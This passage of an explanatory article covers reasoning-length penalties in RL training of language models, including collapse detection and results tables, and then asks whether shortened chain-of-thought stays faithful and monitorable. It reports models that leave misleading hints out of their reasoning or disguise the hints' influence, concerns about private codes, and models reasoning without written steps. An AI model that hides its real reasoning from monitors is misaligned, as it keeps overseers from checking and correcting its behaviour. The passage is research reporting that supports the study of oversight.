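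Wu and colleagues think the model learns to write words such as "wait" and "however" on hard problems, then overuses them on easy ones. These words often begin another stretch of reasoning. They became more common on both kinds of problem, but more so on hard ones. Longer answers contain more of most words, though, so the increase doesn't show that these words made the answers longer. It also doesn't show that the added length helped on hard problems, where GRPO's division by length may have contributed to longer answers.

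Their remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT), acts only on groups in which all 32 answers are right. It cuts off any answer that runs more than three standard deviations past the group's average length, then scores it again. The cut normally removes the final result, so the answer now scores 0. If it is the only answer in the group that scores 0, its advantage is −5.57, the most negative value possible in a group of 32. The rule has no effect in groups of ten or fewer, because no answer there can be more than three standard deviations longer than the average.

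Wu and colleagues trained each model with a limit of either 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and tested it with room for 32,768:

| Model and test | Before training | DOT, 4,000 limit | DOT, 8,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 43.1%, 3,342 | 52.2%, 5,151 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.1%, 13,088 | 54.8%, 2,958 | 62.6%, 4,903 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 72.4%, 10,299 | 65.3%, 2,622 | 73.2%, 4,151 |
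| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.0%, 5,483 | 89.2%, 1,249 | 89.9%, 1,423 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.2%, 4,026 | 93.4%, 1,008 | 94.3%, 1,293 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 94.3%, 3,557 | 94.5%, 861 | 95.0%, 1,369 |

These results partly support both sides. With the 8,000 limit, every model used less than half its original tokens and became more accurate, which means much of the original text was unnecessary. But the models trained with the 4,000 limit scored about 8 or 9 points lower on AIME than those trained with the 8,000 limit, and less than 1 point lower on MATH-500, so the extra length helped much more on hard problems. Some of the difference may come from training rather than from the length of the test answers, because the looser limit lets a model finish harder problems and learn from them.

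The spillover can also run from easy problems to hard ones. DOT altered only about 0.5% of the answers, all to problems the model had solved every time, but the model's choices of words such as "wait" soon became nearly deterministic. Wu and colleagues added a KL penalty on selected tokens to slow this. The length limit also applied to hard problems, so DOT alone can't account for how much the AIME answers shortened.

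### Reading a training curve

The following invented training run shows how a developer could tell useful compression from collapse. The tests allow up to 32,000 tokens per answer, and the AIME scores are averaged over 32 answers to each problem.

| Step | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88%, 5,000 tokens | 30%, 12,000 tokens |
| 200 | 89%, 4,000 | 32%, 10,000 |
| 400 | 89%, 2,600 | 31%, 7,500 |
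| 600 | 88%, 1,500 | 24%, 4,000 |
| 800 | 83%, 800 | 15%, 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 76%, 450 | 9%, 900 |

Lee and colleagues define collapse as fewer than about 500 tokens and a lasting 5% loss of accuracy. This run meets that criterion only at step 1,000, when AIME accuracy has already fallen by more than two thirds. The criterion is useful for classifying finished runs, but it is met too late to serve as a warning. The 500-token threshold may also be too low. Lee and colleagues mark the onset of collapse in their own results at averages between 832 and 1,634 tokens, although those counts cover the whole answer and not only the reasoning.

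A collapse shows up earlier on AIME than on MATH-500, which is easier. At step 600, MATH-500 accuracy is still at its starting level, but AIME accuracy has dropped from 31% to 24%. With the 4,000 limit, Wu and colleagues' 32B model similarly lost 7 points on AIME and none on MATH-500. Detecting such a drop on AIME requires many answers per problem. With 32 answers to each of 30 problems, the standard error from random sampling is at most 1.6 points, so a 7-point drop is unlikely to be chance. With one answer per problem, the standard error can reach 9 points.

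Length fell before accuracy in this run, but length also falls when compression is harmless. Lee and colleagues trained two runs with the same reward, and one later collapsed. At step 400, that run had the same accuracy as the stable run at step 1,000 and a similar length, so a developer who saw only those two checkpoints couldn't have told which run would collapse. The run that collapsed had shortened by 42% in the previous 200 steps, while the stable run never shortened by more than about 24% in 200 steps. Two runs are too few to establish a reliable rule, but this difference is a reason to test more often after a sudden drop in length. Length also doesn't always fall first, since length and accuracy fell together from the start in the PPO runs that Yuan and colleagues repaired.

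Distance from the reference model may be another sign. In the single-problem runs of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the model trained on a hard problem reached a high reward only after moving much further from the reference model than the models trained on easier problems did.

A single stable run is very weak evidence that a reward is safe. Repeating the run with different random seeds shows how dependable the reward is, but a few repeats still leave much uncertainty. If three runs finish without a collapse, the true chance of collapse could still be as high as 63%, using a 95% confidence limit. After five such runs, it could be as high as 45%.

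The comparison also depends on how many tokens the model may use. Suppose the limit on AIME is 4,000 tokens instead of 32,000, and the models from steps 0, 400 and 600 score 8%, 17% and 20%. The step-600 model now scores highest because more of its answers finish. It is an improvement for someone limited to 4,000 tokens, but it has lost accuracy that longer answers used to provide. Testing every checkpoint at both limits shows both the gain and the loss, which testing each model only at its own training limit would hide.

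Other test settings also matter. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, DLER barely changed the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024. When Wu and colleagues retested the released model and its starting model with the same prompt and sampling settings, the released model scored 50.6% and the starting model scored 55.1%.

In the invented run, step 400 is the checkpoint to keep. It uses about half the original tokens on MATH-500 and has lost no accuracy on either test. With further training, accuracy falls first on hard problems.

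### Does shorter reasoning tell the reader less?

People and automated monitors read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to find out why it gave an answer. Shorter reasoning can be just as accurate and still be less useful to them.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using ThinkPrune's length limit, the Kimi k1.5 penalty, or L1's target length set to 512, 1,000 or 3,000 tokens. This made 15 combinations of model and length setting.

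To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict each model's answer to a question similar to one it had already answered. The predictors did this with and without seeing its reasoning on the first question. If their accuracy is $a_{\text{with}}$ and $a_{\text{without}}$, the score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

so a rise from 60% to 70% scores 25%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. For Olmo3 7B with L1, reasoning became about 70% shorter and the score dropped from 38.4% to around 21%. But with the Kimi penalty, Qwen3 8B's reasoning became 65% shorter and its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

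Most of the loss came from less consistent answers. When predicting diabetes from patient records before training, Olmo3 relied mainly on glucose and gave its most common answer 99.4% of the time when asked repeatedly. After training with L1 and a 1,000-token target, this fell to 83.5%. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk, but its answers followed glucose less reliably, so reading the reasoning helped the predictors less. Across the 15 combinations, the score correlated much more strongly with consistency (0.87) than with length (0.46).

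The main comparison is with the models before training, so further training on mathematics could have caused some of the inconsistency. ThinkPrune shortened the reasoning of two models by 29% and 42% without lowering the score, so neither this kind of training nor shorter reasoning is always harmful.

The researchers also measured monitorability, or whether a monitor that sees only the reasoning can detect that something in the prompt changed the answer. When the prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear, monitors did almost as well as before, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Monitors did worse on medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. With L1's 512-token target, the monitorability score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.2 for all three models.

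Some of the shortened reasoning left out the hint. Among Qwen3 8B's responses that gave the hinted answer, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the hint, up from 6% before training. Qwen3 4B more often mentioned the hint as agreeing with its medical argument, which hid the hint's influence on the answer. L1 uses the same trained weights at every target length, so the extra loss at 512 tokens must come from asking for shorter reasoning, not from a difference in training.

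Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found a smaller loss in a larger model. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a length penalty on correct answers only. Another model then rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. The combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME. The rating model may score reasoning as more complete just because it is longer, so these ratings are weaker evidence than a test of whether monitors miss something.

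Further training recovered part of the loss. For each prompt $x$, the model wrote several pieces of reasoning $z_k$, each followed by an output $o_k$. The reward for reasoning $z_i$ depended on how much more likely it made its own output than the whole set did on average:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\log\frac{\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)}{\frac1n\sum_k\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)}$$

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others, the average is 0.35. The program takes the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.35, which is 0.83, and divides it by the output's length. A second term discourages changes in which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, to keep the model from developing a private code. On GPQA-Diamond, this training recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME, it recovered only 24% of the rating and kept about 73% of the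 reduction.

Earlier results were mixed too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, and 2026 experiments by Kaufmann and colleagues, in which a length penalty reduced monitorability on toy tasks. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, but this general finding did not come from a test of length penalties.

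### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports the institute's estimate that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached at most 6 minutes.

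*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, links the ability to reason without written steps to better prediction of text in pretraining and to some changes in architecture, so it would be a mistake to blame length penalties for this trend. The study links reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text to a different ability, control over what the written reasoning contains.

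A looped language model runs the same layers several times before producing each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) increased the number of loops from four to eight and found no significant correlation between changes in reasoning length and changes in monitorability. Length stayed fairly stable on most tasks, so this was a weak test of whether length affects monitorability.

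A model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down could respond to a length penalty by omitting steps and still give the right answer. Its accuracy might not drop even on hard problems, so a developer who wants readable reasoning has to test readability separately.
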